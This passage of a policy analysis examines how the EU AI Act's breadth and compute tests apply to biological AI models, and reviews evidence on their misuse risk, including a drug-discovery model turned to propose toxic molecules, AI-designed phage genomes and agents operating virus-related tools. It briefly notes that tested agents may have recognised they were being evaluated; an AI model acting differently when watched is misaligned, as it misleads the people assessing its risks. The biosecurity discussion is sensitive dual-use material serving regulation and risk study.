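|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.5 |
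| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2.85 | None |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | None |
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.61 | None |

They write that a cut-off of 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and includes models that people intuitively consider general, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their results, just below the cut-off. LLaMA-3.1 405B would also miss it, though Meta trained that model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the Act's upper-tier threshold. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass.

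The models at the bottom of the table are even harder to reconcile with the law. GPT-3.5-Turbo fails at every cut-off, yet it belongs to the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, which did more than any other product to make lawmakers regulate general-purpose AI. LLaMA-3.2 1B does even worse, but the Commission's compute sample includes a language model of that size trained with well over 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's criterion would therefore include models that every cut-off from 3.0 upwards excludes.

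A cut-off of 2.0 would include GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the problem is with the numbers and not necessarily with the method. Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of cut-off to the responsible authority and expect it to need regular revision as models improve. If the authority raised the cut-off to keep up with the best models, an older model could stop counting as general-purpose without having changed.

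### A model that can't read the question

The framework's preliminary step is the part most relevant to the dispute over biology. Before any testing, Burden and colleagues exclude models that can't receive instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions don't have to be in English, and a few worked examples are enough.

A DNA model may pass this step. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested whether Evo 2 could learn rules unrelated to biology. They wrote strings of eight zeros and ones in DNA letters, using one randomly chosen letter for zero and another for one. Each string came with the result of applying a hidden rule, such as reversing the order or flipping every digit. After seeing these examples, the model had to apply the rule to a new string.

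Across 100 rules, the two larger versions of Evo 2 gave exactly the right answer more than 40% of the time when given 128 examples. Qwen3-14B, a language model trained with a similar amount of compute, got close to 35% on the same rules written in random digits. Both did better than always guessing the most common result.

Breslow and colleagues concede that their comparison with Qwen3 probably favors Evo 2, because it uses long strings of a few repeated symbols, and that Qwen3 improved enormously when they used ordinary zeros and ones. With only one example, Evo 2 did worse than the simple guessing method. The researchers claim to have shown that a DNA model can learn this way, not that it learns better than a language model. Scoring 40% on small puzzles also falls far short of competently performing a wide range of tasks. Still, the result weakens the claim that a model without human language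 can only do what its training data are about.

ESM3 is a less clear case. Users can give it part of a protein sequence, a shape or some keywords, and these might count as instructions. But every request is for some property or part of a protein, so someone applying the test strictly could exclude the model because its tasks aren't "flexible".

If both models passed, the tester would then have to give them the ADeLe questions, which come from benchmarks written for language models. Neither model could read them. Burden and colleagues say tests should suit the kind of input and output a model uses. Their list of common kinds includes text, images, audio, movement and tables, but not biological sequences. They call the list incomplete, so someone could write a version of the questions for proteins.

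Whoever wrote that version would decide the result by choosing the questions. If it used puzzles like those of Breslow and colleagues, a protein model would probably score badly, though many people would find the same puzzles easy. If it asked for a protein's shape given its amino acids, ESM3 would do very well. Almost nobody could answer that question unaided, so it would rank near the top of a scale based on human ability. A score of zero on the English version would show only that ESM3 can't read English.

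Burden and colleagues partly acknowledge this in a footnote to their framework. They write that the definitions of "tasks" and "wide range" depend on each other, since a regulator can reach the same result by counting either abilities or specific problems if it adjusts how many it requires. Their method measures breadth across mental abilities. It doesn't show whether breadth across problems in biology should count, because they made that choice before any testing.

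### Models that read both English and proteins

Since 2024 developers have increasingly combined language with biological data. *TheBioCollection* (2026) surveys several such models. NatureLM is a single model that treats small molecules, proteins, DNA, RNA and materials as sequences. SciReasoner combines language with scientific data and is further trained in reasoning. A company selling access to a large model of this kind might have duties under the Act that the seller of a protein-only model doesn't, even if the two models gave a biologist much the same help.

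Intern-S1 is fairly easy to classify. Its developers trained it on more than 2.5 trillion tokens of scientific data, but *Intern-S1* (2025) reports that it is also among the best open models at general reasoning. It is a general model with extensive scientific knowledge, so it falls within the definition.

*BioMatrix* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify as narrow or general. It took 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen3 and trained them further on text, molecules and proteins. The result can read and write both English and protein structures. It matched or came close to the best existing methods on 77 of 80 tasks.

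Those 80 tasks fall into six categories, and all of them concern molecules or proteins, so they could be counted as 80 tasks, six or one. Pei and colleagues also fine-tuned separate variants for different groups of tasks. If each variant is a separate model, none performed all 80. BioMatrix can produce text and inherits enough compute from Qwen3 to meet the Commission's criterion, but its provider could still argue that it does only a narrow set of tasks.

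LOGOS has the opposite profile. It covers proteins, antibodies, small molecules, chemical reactions and materials, but Pei and colleagues list it as having no natural language, so it can't hold a conversation. A lawyer could still argue that LOGOS generates text, because *TheBioCollection* describes the model's notation as a "text-based scientific grammar" and the Commission already counts computer code as text. A regulator that required breadth across fields would also have to decide whether biology, chemistry and materials science are three fields or one.

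Developers can also connect two existing models. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) describes attaching Qwen3 to a small version of Evo 2, or to the small version of ESM3, through an added layer that translates the biological model's internal numbers into a form the language model can use. The biological model doesn't change. A user can then ask a question in English about a DNA sequence and get an answer in English.

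Sun and colleagues identify the combination of a biological model and a language model as a source of legal uncertainty. If the combination counts as one model, its language component probably brings it within the definition of general-purpose AI. If it counts as a system, the biological component keeps whatever status it had before. So a developer could release a pure protein model without obligations, and a month later somebody else could give it the ability to answer questions.

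### When a modifier becomes a provider

Whether a second developer has any obligations depends mostly on how much compute their modification uses. The European Commission treats someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model as the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

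BioMatrix is nowhere near this. Breslow and colleagues report that Qwen3's training used 36 trillion tokens. Pei and colleagues added 304.4 billion. The number of parameters is nearly the same before and after, so it cancels out:

304.4 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.85%

BioMatrix's developers would have needed about 12 trillion tokens, 39 times as many as they used, to reach the one-third threshold in the Commission's criterion. The criterion therefore indicates that they wouldn't be the model's provider even if they sold it in the EU.

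The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute, and the Commission wanted to treat developers who modify large and small models equally. The Commission also expects a modification above the one-third threshold to involve enough new data to matter for copyright. A developer who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model is in the upper tier. In that case the new version is too, and the developer must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

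If the modifier can't determine or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 FLOP for lower-tier models and a third of 10^25 for upper-tier ones. Oddly, this means a modifier's obligations can depend on whether it knows the original compute. If a laboratory further trains a lower-tier model with 70 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of chemistry, it uses about 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which exceeds the substitute threshold of 3.3 × 10^22. If the laboratory then learned that the original training had used 15 trillion tokens, its own training would amount to less than 1% of the original compute and it would have no obligations.

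Two companies could also end up with very similar models but different duties, depending on which model they started from. A company that trains Qwen3-14B on DNA using 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP adds less than a tenth of the original compute, so under the one-third rule it isn't a provider. A company that uses the same amount of compute to teach the largest Evo 2 English also adds about a tenth. But the one-third rule covers only changes to models that are already general-purpose. If Evo 2 isn't one, the second company has arguably developed a new general-purpose model and owes the ordinary duties of a provider.

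It is less clear how to count compute when models are joined. Suppose a developer connects the largest Evo 2 to Qwen3-4B and trains only the layer between them. Evo 2's original training used about two and a half times as much compute as Qwen3-4B's. If Evo 2's compute counts as part of the modification to Qwen3-4B, training one small layer makes the developer a provider. The Commission tells upper-tier providers to include the compute behind weights they integrate, but doesn't address this case in the lower tier. The natural reading is that only new training counts there.

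### Small changes in compute, large changes in ability

A short training run on virology data can give a language model a dangerous skill while using far less than one third of the original model's training compute. The developer could still count as a provider under the European Commission's general principle, which looks for a significant change in capabilities or systemic risk, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the guidelines give no example of a modifier who becomes a provider below that figure. The Commission's FAQ presents the figure as the test and tells developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

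In a companion study from the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. They suggest measuring the change directly, by scoring the model on the same four abilities before and after it is altered and adding up the absolute differences. If the scores go from 4.0 on all four to 4.0, 4.2, 4.0 and 3.9, the distance is 0.3. A regulator would choose how large the distance must be for the model to count as new.

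Virology isn't one of the four abilities, so a model could become much better at designing viruses while its measured distance from the original stayed close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that their preferred method doesn't detect improvements in a few specific tasks. They also describe comparing the two versions' answers question by question, which would better detect improvements in biology if the questions covered it. They prefer the broader measure because the Act defines general-purpose AI models by the range of tasks they can perform. This is consistent with the Act, but it means that the measure, like the Act's definition, can miss narrow abilities in modified models.

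*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses putting more responsibility on the original developer, who could block fine-tuning above a compute limit or refuse access to customers who have broken the rules before. A company could do this if it offers fine-tuning through its own servers, but not if it has published its weights.

### If the line can move

People who want breadth to be the trigger lose the least if the line can be moved, because they care mainly about chatbots and similar models, which are general under almost any method of counting. But they would have to admit that, for scientific models, the Commission is choosing where to draw the line rather than discovering it.

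A movable line is both helpful and awkward for Hopkins and for Qureshi and colleagues. Because the line can move, the Commission could reasonably count structure prediction and enzyme design as distinct tasks. But a provider could reasonably count them as one, and a later Commission could change its mind, so a company facing a fine would argue that it had no fair warning.

Supporters of a hazard-based trigger gain the most, because if officials have to choose a level of detail anyway, they might as well ask openly whether a model is dangerous. However, a hazard-based trigger also raises the problem of where to draw lines, such as which data count as sensitive.

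As more biological models are trained on English, more of them will meet the Commission's criterion without becoming more dangerous, so scientists who want to stay outside the rules will be less certain that they can. A laboratory could avoid meeting the criterion by leaving out the language component, but its model would then be less convenient for honest users and still usable by a skilled attacker. The one-third rule protects most academic fine-tuning, but not a laboratory that trains its own hybrid model from scratch.

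Better tests could resolve part of the dispute. Researchers could extend the work of Breslow and colleagues from small puzzles to useful tasks outside biology, such as sorting records or spotting errors in tables, with all the examples written in DNA or protein letters. If the largest sequence models did these tasks competently, even a sceptic should accept that they have breadth. If they failed, those who consider them general would have to rely entirely on their breadth within biology.

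Researchers could also check whether skills within biology are correlated across models. If the models that predict shapes best are nearly always the best at designing enzymes too, the two skills look more like one underlying ability. But results from Burden and colleagues suggest that by this test even a chatbot would have only one ability, because language models that are good at logic also tend to be good at everything else measured.

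Benchmarks cannot settle whether "a wide range of distinct tasks" can lie within a single science, because that depends on what Article 3(63) means. The AI Office could take a position by classifying a particular model, ideally one like LOGOS that covers several sciences without using English, and explaining its decision. If the provider challenged that decision, the Court of Justice would have to decide how finely the law divides tasks.

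## How dangerous are the models left outside?

Where the AI Office or a court draws the line between narrow and general models matters mainly if some of the models that fail the breadth tests are dangerous. If some of them could help someone start an epidemic, a badly drawn line would leave nobody with a duty to check for that danger.

Direct evidence is scarce, because nobody can lawfully ask volunteers to try to build a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts write for governments, explains that researchers usually rely on harmless stand-in tasks and that governments classify some of the relevant data. It adds that chemical risks have been studied less than biological ones. The remaining evidence consists of surveys of published models, a few demonstrations and some tests of whether AI agents can run these models for people who don't know how.

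### Thirteen tools out of 57

In September 2025, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a risk index of AI tools for biology. According to *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and sorted them into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design. It then chose 57 of the most advanced tools and rated each on its potential for misuse, its maturity and how easily people could get it.

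RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools red, meaning high concern. Another 15 were amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) are fully open source.

The team picked the 57 tools because they were at the frontier, so there is no reason to expect a quarter of all 1,131 to be rated red. The 13 red tools are about 1% of the total, and most of the others have no rating. The figure for openness also partly reflects the method, because a tool that anyone can download scores higher than an identical one with restricted access. RAND calls existing assessments mostly static and descriptive. The index is a reasonable guide to which tools need testing, but it can't replace the tests.

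The team's research is also becoming dated. Most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the team studied them, and RAND is now building an observatory that would rate new tools as they appear.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) lists ESM3 and EVEscape among the tools that the index marked for immediate attention. EVEscape, which estimates how viruses might change to escape people's immunity, is much like the hypothetical single-task virus model that fails every breadth test. ESM3 is among the broadest biological models. Two examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that expert raters can be as worried about a very narrow model as about a broad one.

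### Few safeguards and few tests

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, covered more recent models in less depth. Its database contains 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most are specialised biological models, and a few are frontier language models such as GPT-5.2. Only 3.2% of the models (about 38) have any documented safeguard, and over half of those are frontier language models. Among the rest, the share is 1.4% (about 17 models).

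Formal assessments of misuse risk are about as rare. Developers documented one before release for 2.5% of the models. Of these, 60% were frontier language models and the rest were about a dozen specialised models. An earlier survey of 375 biological tools, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also found safeguards in only 3%.

A model without safeguards isn't necessarily dangerous. One that predicts how tightly a heart drug binds to its target doesn't need a virus filter. Epoch AI's method could also have missed some safeguards. A language model extracted the information from most of the papers, and staff then checked every safeguard it had found, which would remove false positives but not reveal safeguards it had overlooked. Even so, the true share of models with safeguards would have to be many times higher to change the conclusion.

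The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has also studied the field. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) analysed 480 biological models. Their study isn't independent of Epoch AI's work, because 383 of the models came from another Epoch AI dataset. The other 97 were added from literature reviews.

Ruiz Serra and colleagues found that most progress is in protein science and that predictive models outnumber generative ones. They warn against treating a high benchmark score as proof that a model is ready for use. AlphaFold and Evo 2 are well known and free, but neither has been fully assessed for readiness for clinical or industrial use. Their most important conclusion for regulators is that the AI Act and the proposed Biotech Act rely on methods that don't yet exist for evaluating biological foundation models. They also list the dual-use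 risk of openly released models among the significant uncertainties.

That is a problem for anyone who wants a hazard-based trigger, since such a rule needs a test, and equally for anyone who says the excluded models are safe.

Surveys differ on how open the field is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most biological AI tools are open-weight. Epoch AI finds open weights for only about 23% of its models, although 58% come with the code to run them and 46% with the training data. Ruiz Serra and colleagues find that nearly half of their models have neither public weights nor public training code. The samples and definitions differ, and Epoch AI's database includes hundreds of obscure academic models whose developers may have neglected to upload the weights. The most advanced tools seem to be more open than the average one, judging by the red group in the risk index.

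### What developers do voluntarily

Epoch AI's percentages imply that about 11 of the roughly 17 specialised models with safeguards use some form of safety training after the main training run, and six leave dangerous sequences out of the training data. Only one filters requests or outputs during use, which is the standard method for chatbots.

Some developers have withheld data from their models, as Evo 2's did with data on certain viruses and other pathogens. Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, its protein-design model. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* promotes a more general version of this, "managed access", in which the developer rates a tool's risk, offers different levels of access and checks that users are legitimate. RAND plans a calculator that developers could use to estimate their own models' risk and find suitable precautions.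 Experts disagree about how robust these voluntary measures are.

The law requires none of these precautions for a model that fails the breadth test, so a laboratory that takes them bears the cost, while a competitor that skips them can publish sooner.

### The toxic-molecule exercise of 2022

The best-known demonstration is older than all the laws discussed here. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses AI to search for drugs, was preparing a conference talk on how people could misuse its technology. Its scientists used the company's own model to propose toxic molecules. The model produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022).

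Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022) published the result as a warning in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* and withheld the operational details. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called on drug-discovery companies to treat the paper as a "wake-up call".

Some of the candidates were known chemical-warfare agents. Others were new structures that the software predicted to be even more toxic, but nobody made or tested any of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug-design methods, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can use a drug-design model to find potentially toxic molecules, but not that the new molecules were actually toxic.

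The known agents are not much of a discovery, since chemists have had them for decades. The new ones would matter more if the predictions were right, but an attacker would have to rely on an untested prediction and then make the substance, and the controls on chemicals would still apply. Regulators should worry that it took so little to turn an ordinary commercial model into a source of candidates. Presumably many other drug-discovery models could be used the same way.

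The model's training compute seems not to have been published, but a rough estimate can be compared with the thresholds. By the Commission's figures, one A100 chip running for a month performs about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. Even if the company had trained its model on one chip for that long, the total would be less than half a percent of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose AI model and a tiny fraction of the 10^26 FLOP in the American state laws.

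### Virus genomes that worked

The 2022 exercise produced only designs on a computer. In 2025 a group at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research institute in California, used the models Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and then built what it had designed. King, Driscoll and colleagues reported the work in *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, which *Science* published in August 2026.

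The group made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 of them, a little over 5%, produced viable viruses, according to CAS, a scientific information service of the American Chemical Society. A mixture of the new phages cleared *E. coli* strains that had become resistant to the natural phage, which a comparable mixture of natural phages couldn't do.

The viruses don't infect people. King and colleagues also used a well-studied natural phage as their template, so the models didn't start from nothing. Phages of this kind have very short genomes. CAS adds that for longer genomes, the number of designs a laboratory has to build and screen grows much faster than the cost of computing.

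*From prompts to genomes*, a 2026 paper on AI-driven sequence design, cautions against reading too much into the result. DNA written by a model may look natural but not be able to copy itself, regulate its genes and complete a life cycle. The paper also distinguishes between generating a sequence from other sequences and designing one to meet a specification. A biologist who wants a virus with certain properties can't just describe them and expect a working genome.

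The table compares the compute used for these demonstrations with the thresholds. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* reports that Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters. The model was trained on about 300 billion letters of DNA, so the usual formula gives a training compute of 6 × 7 billion × 300 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^23 (Commission's criterion) | Compared with 10^26 (US state laws) |
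|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery model, 2022 | Unknown; 3.6 × 10^20 if one chip ran for a month | Under 0.5% | Under 0.001% |
| Evo 1 | About 1.3 × 10^22 | About 13% | About 0.01% |
| Evo 2, smaller version | About 10^23 | Roughly equal | About 0.1% |
| Evo 2, larger version | About 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 times | About 2% |

None of these models meets the Commission's criterion, because none generates language or pictures. None comes close to the American threshold either. Even the 10^23 threshold for biological sequences in the revoked US executive order would not have covered Evo 1, one of the two models the phage group used.

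Epoch AI finds that biological models whose developers reported training compute used between 10^17 and 10^24 FLOP. By the Commission's chip figures, one A100 could perform the lowest amount in about 12 minutes. Epoch AI thinks that the supply and quality of data limit these models more than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts the risk of a biological tool.

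### The sceptics, and what has changed since

A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that no available AI tool could design a new, working virus from scratch. The committee thought the main obstacle was missing knowledge, which a bigger model wouldn't supply. A virus has to interact with the cells it infects and with the immune system, and no dataset linked enough genetic sequences to their effects on replication, spread and disease for a model to learn how these interactions work.

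The phage result appeared a few months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a model generating "a significantly modified virus from scratch", although the model worked from a template. The committee's statement arguably still holds if "from scratch" rules out using a template, but on a looser reading it was out of date within the year.

The committee's more basic point has held up better. A laboratory can quickly and safely test whether a phage works by checking whether it kills bacteria. There is no such easy test of whether a virus would spread between people or make them ill, and the phage experiment added no data on either. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that AI can't write a functioning viral genome, but it provides little evidence about designing a human pathogen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* goes further, stating that some models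 can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. However, many AI-generated designs fail when someone makes them.

In a 2025 paper, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on the biological risks of chatbots and biological AI tools. They found that the research was new, often speculative and limited in its methods, and they saw no evidence of an immediate risk from the models of that time. Their main criticism was that researchers test what a model knows and then draw conclusions about weapons. An attacker also needs materials, practical skill, a laboratory and a way to use the weapon, and a model that helps with one step may leave the others as hard as before.

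Peppin and colleagues doubt that the danger is large today, but they recommend focusing on models built for biological purposes, and on language models that do well at biological tasks, instead of on all general-purpose models. The EU's criterion does not single out these models.

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in 2025. In it, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of constructing a virus. One group had only the internet, and the other also had leading language models. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that about 5% of the group with language models completed all the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the group without, a difference well within what chance could produce.

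On single tasks, the group with language models usually did somewhat better. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that their success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. The trial does clearly show that the laboratory work is hard, because more than nine in ten people failed with or without AI.

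Other evidence suggests the danger is greater. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models without safeguards gave substantial help on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Another study found that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since, so its result is best read as a measure of that year's models rather than an upper limit on what models can do.

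### Agents that run the tools

Most biological tools are awkward to use. They often have no proper interface, and users have to prepare input files, choose settings and interpret errors. This has probably kept many untrained people away, but an AI agent (a language model that can plan and carry out a series of steps on a computer) might do this work for them.

Lee and colleagues at RAND tested this in the most detailed study so far, published in June 2026. They used seven recent language models. Four were closed, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and three had open weights (DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6).

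In the first part, the agents had to name the right tool for a job. They answered 61 questions in two formats, three times each. When a question described only a function, such as designing a protein, six of the seven agents scored above 80% on the multiple-choice version. When it described a biological project with some risk attached, many scores fell to between 30% and 70%. Refusals account for part of the drop, but accuracy also fell on the questions the agents answered.

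In the second part, the agents had to use two tools, with ten attempts at each version of a task. One task was to use EVEscape to reproduce calculations its makers had published. The other was to use ESM3 to redesign a protein, either a harmless fluorescent one or one from the influenza virus. The agents generally navigated the software and took sensible steps, but few were perfectly reliable. A single data-handling mistake often spoiled an attempt. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 declined most of the work involving viral proteins, or their makers' filters blocked them.

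The open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones on the fluorescent protein task, but Lee and colleagues point out that the task was too basic to reveal a gap in real design ability. Giving the agents more biological background didn't reliably help, which suggests that a user's knowledge of biology mattered less than one might think.

Agents have improved quickly. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI test in which a specially trained version of GPT-4o completed a task with AlphaFold 10% of the time and the newer o1 never did. The tasks were different, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

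The study's limits could make the agents look either less or more capable than they are. The agents worked alone from a single instruction, and a person who stayed to correct small errors would probably have got better results. But the researchers had installed the tools beforehand, which saved the agents a step that beginners often fail at. Some models may also have recognised that they were being tested. Most importantly, Lee and colleagues made nothing in a laboratory and didn't assess whether any of the designs would work. They showed that agents can get biological software to run, but this falls far short of showing that a novice with an agent could produce anything dangerous.

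### The narrow model alone and the pair together

How much danger each model contributes depends mostly on the user. A trained computational biologist can run ESM3 or EVEscape without help, so nearly all the added ability comes from the narrow model. GovAI has this kind of user in mind when it warns that some biological tools could enable deadlier attacks by advancing the scientific frontier rather than by lowering the skill an attacker needs.

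The narrow model alone is close to useless to a novice who can't prepare the input file. The agent makes the narrow model usable, but it can't add an ability that model lacks unless the agent's language model is itself good at biological design. The novice must still do the laboratory work, at which most participants in the 2025 trial failed.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) divides the risk in much the same way. The Forum, an industry body whose members develop the leading general models, says agents could let more people use existing abilities and also help experts reach new ones, by coordinating several tools at once. Like Pannu and colleagues, it worries that testing models one at a time can miss what they do together.

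No one has yet measured that joint effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little research on how much chat interfaces widen access to biological tools, and calls the effect on overall risk unclear. A proper study would give four groups of people neither kind of model, one kind, the other kind, or both, and test them on a harmless laboratory task. The 2025 trial compared only two groups, and neither its design nor RAND's can separate the contributions of the two kinds of model.

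### Would duties on the general model cover the pair?

If most people need an agent to use a narrow tool, regulating the agent might be enough. Defenders of the breadth rule could then justify exempting the narrow model.

The EU AI Act supports this argument up to a point. A provider in the upper tier must assess and mitigate the systemic risks from its model's capabilities. Operating a biological tool for a novice is a capability of the general model, so the assessment should include it, even though Article 55 doesn't mention such tools. The provider could object that the dangerous part, the design, comes from somebody else's software. That objection is fairly weak if the user could never have run the software unaided, and stronger if the agent only tidied an expert's files.

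California's SB 53 deals with such combinations more directly. It excludes harm that a frontier model causes together with other software if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm", which implies that it covers cases where the model did. Turning a novice into a competent user of a virus tool would presumably count as a material contribution.

The coverage has several gaps:

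- A general model below 10^25 FLOP has no risk duties in the EU unless the Commission designates it, and one below 10^26 has none under the American state laws. Small models are getting better at operating software.
- A provider can test its model only with tools that exist at the time. A laboratory may publish a more capable one a week later, and it has no obligation to tell anyone.
- When the general model has open weights, its provider can assess the combination before release but can't watch what people do with it afterwards.

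The last gap matters because the Frontier Model Forum's recommended measures mostly assume a hosted service. The Forum suggests that developers monitor which tools an agent calls and what code it runs, since a warning sign may be spread over many steps and not visible in any single message. It also suggests extra authorisation and human review for risky work. A company can take these measures on its own servers.

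The Forum says that general-model developers can't monitor the wider supply of biological tools and that no single organisation can manage the combined risk. Its members have an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, but they are probably right, because a company that makes a chatbot can't inspect a protein model that a university is about to publish.

Duties on general models therefore most reduce the risk from novices who use a large company's hosted service. They do less to reduce the risk from people who run an open-weight AI agent at home, and nothing to reduce the risk from skilled biologists who never needed an AI agent. Those biologists are also the most likely to complete the laboratory work.
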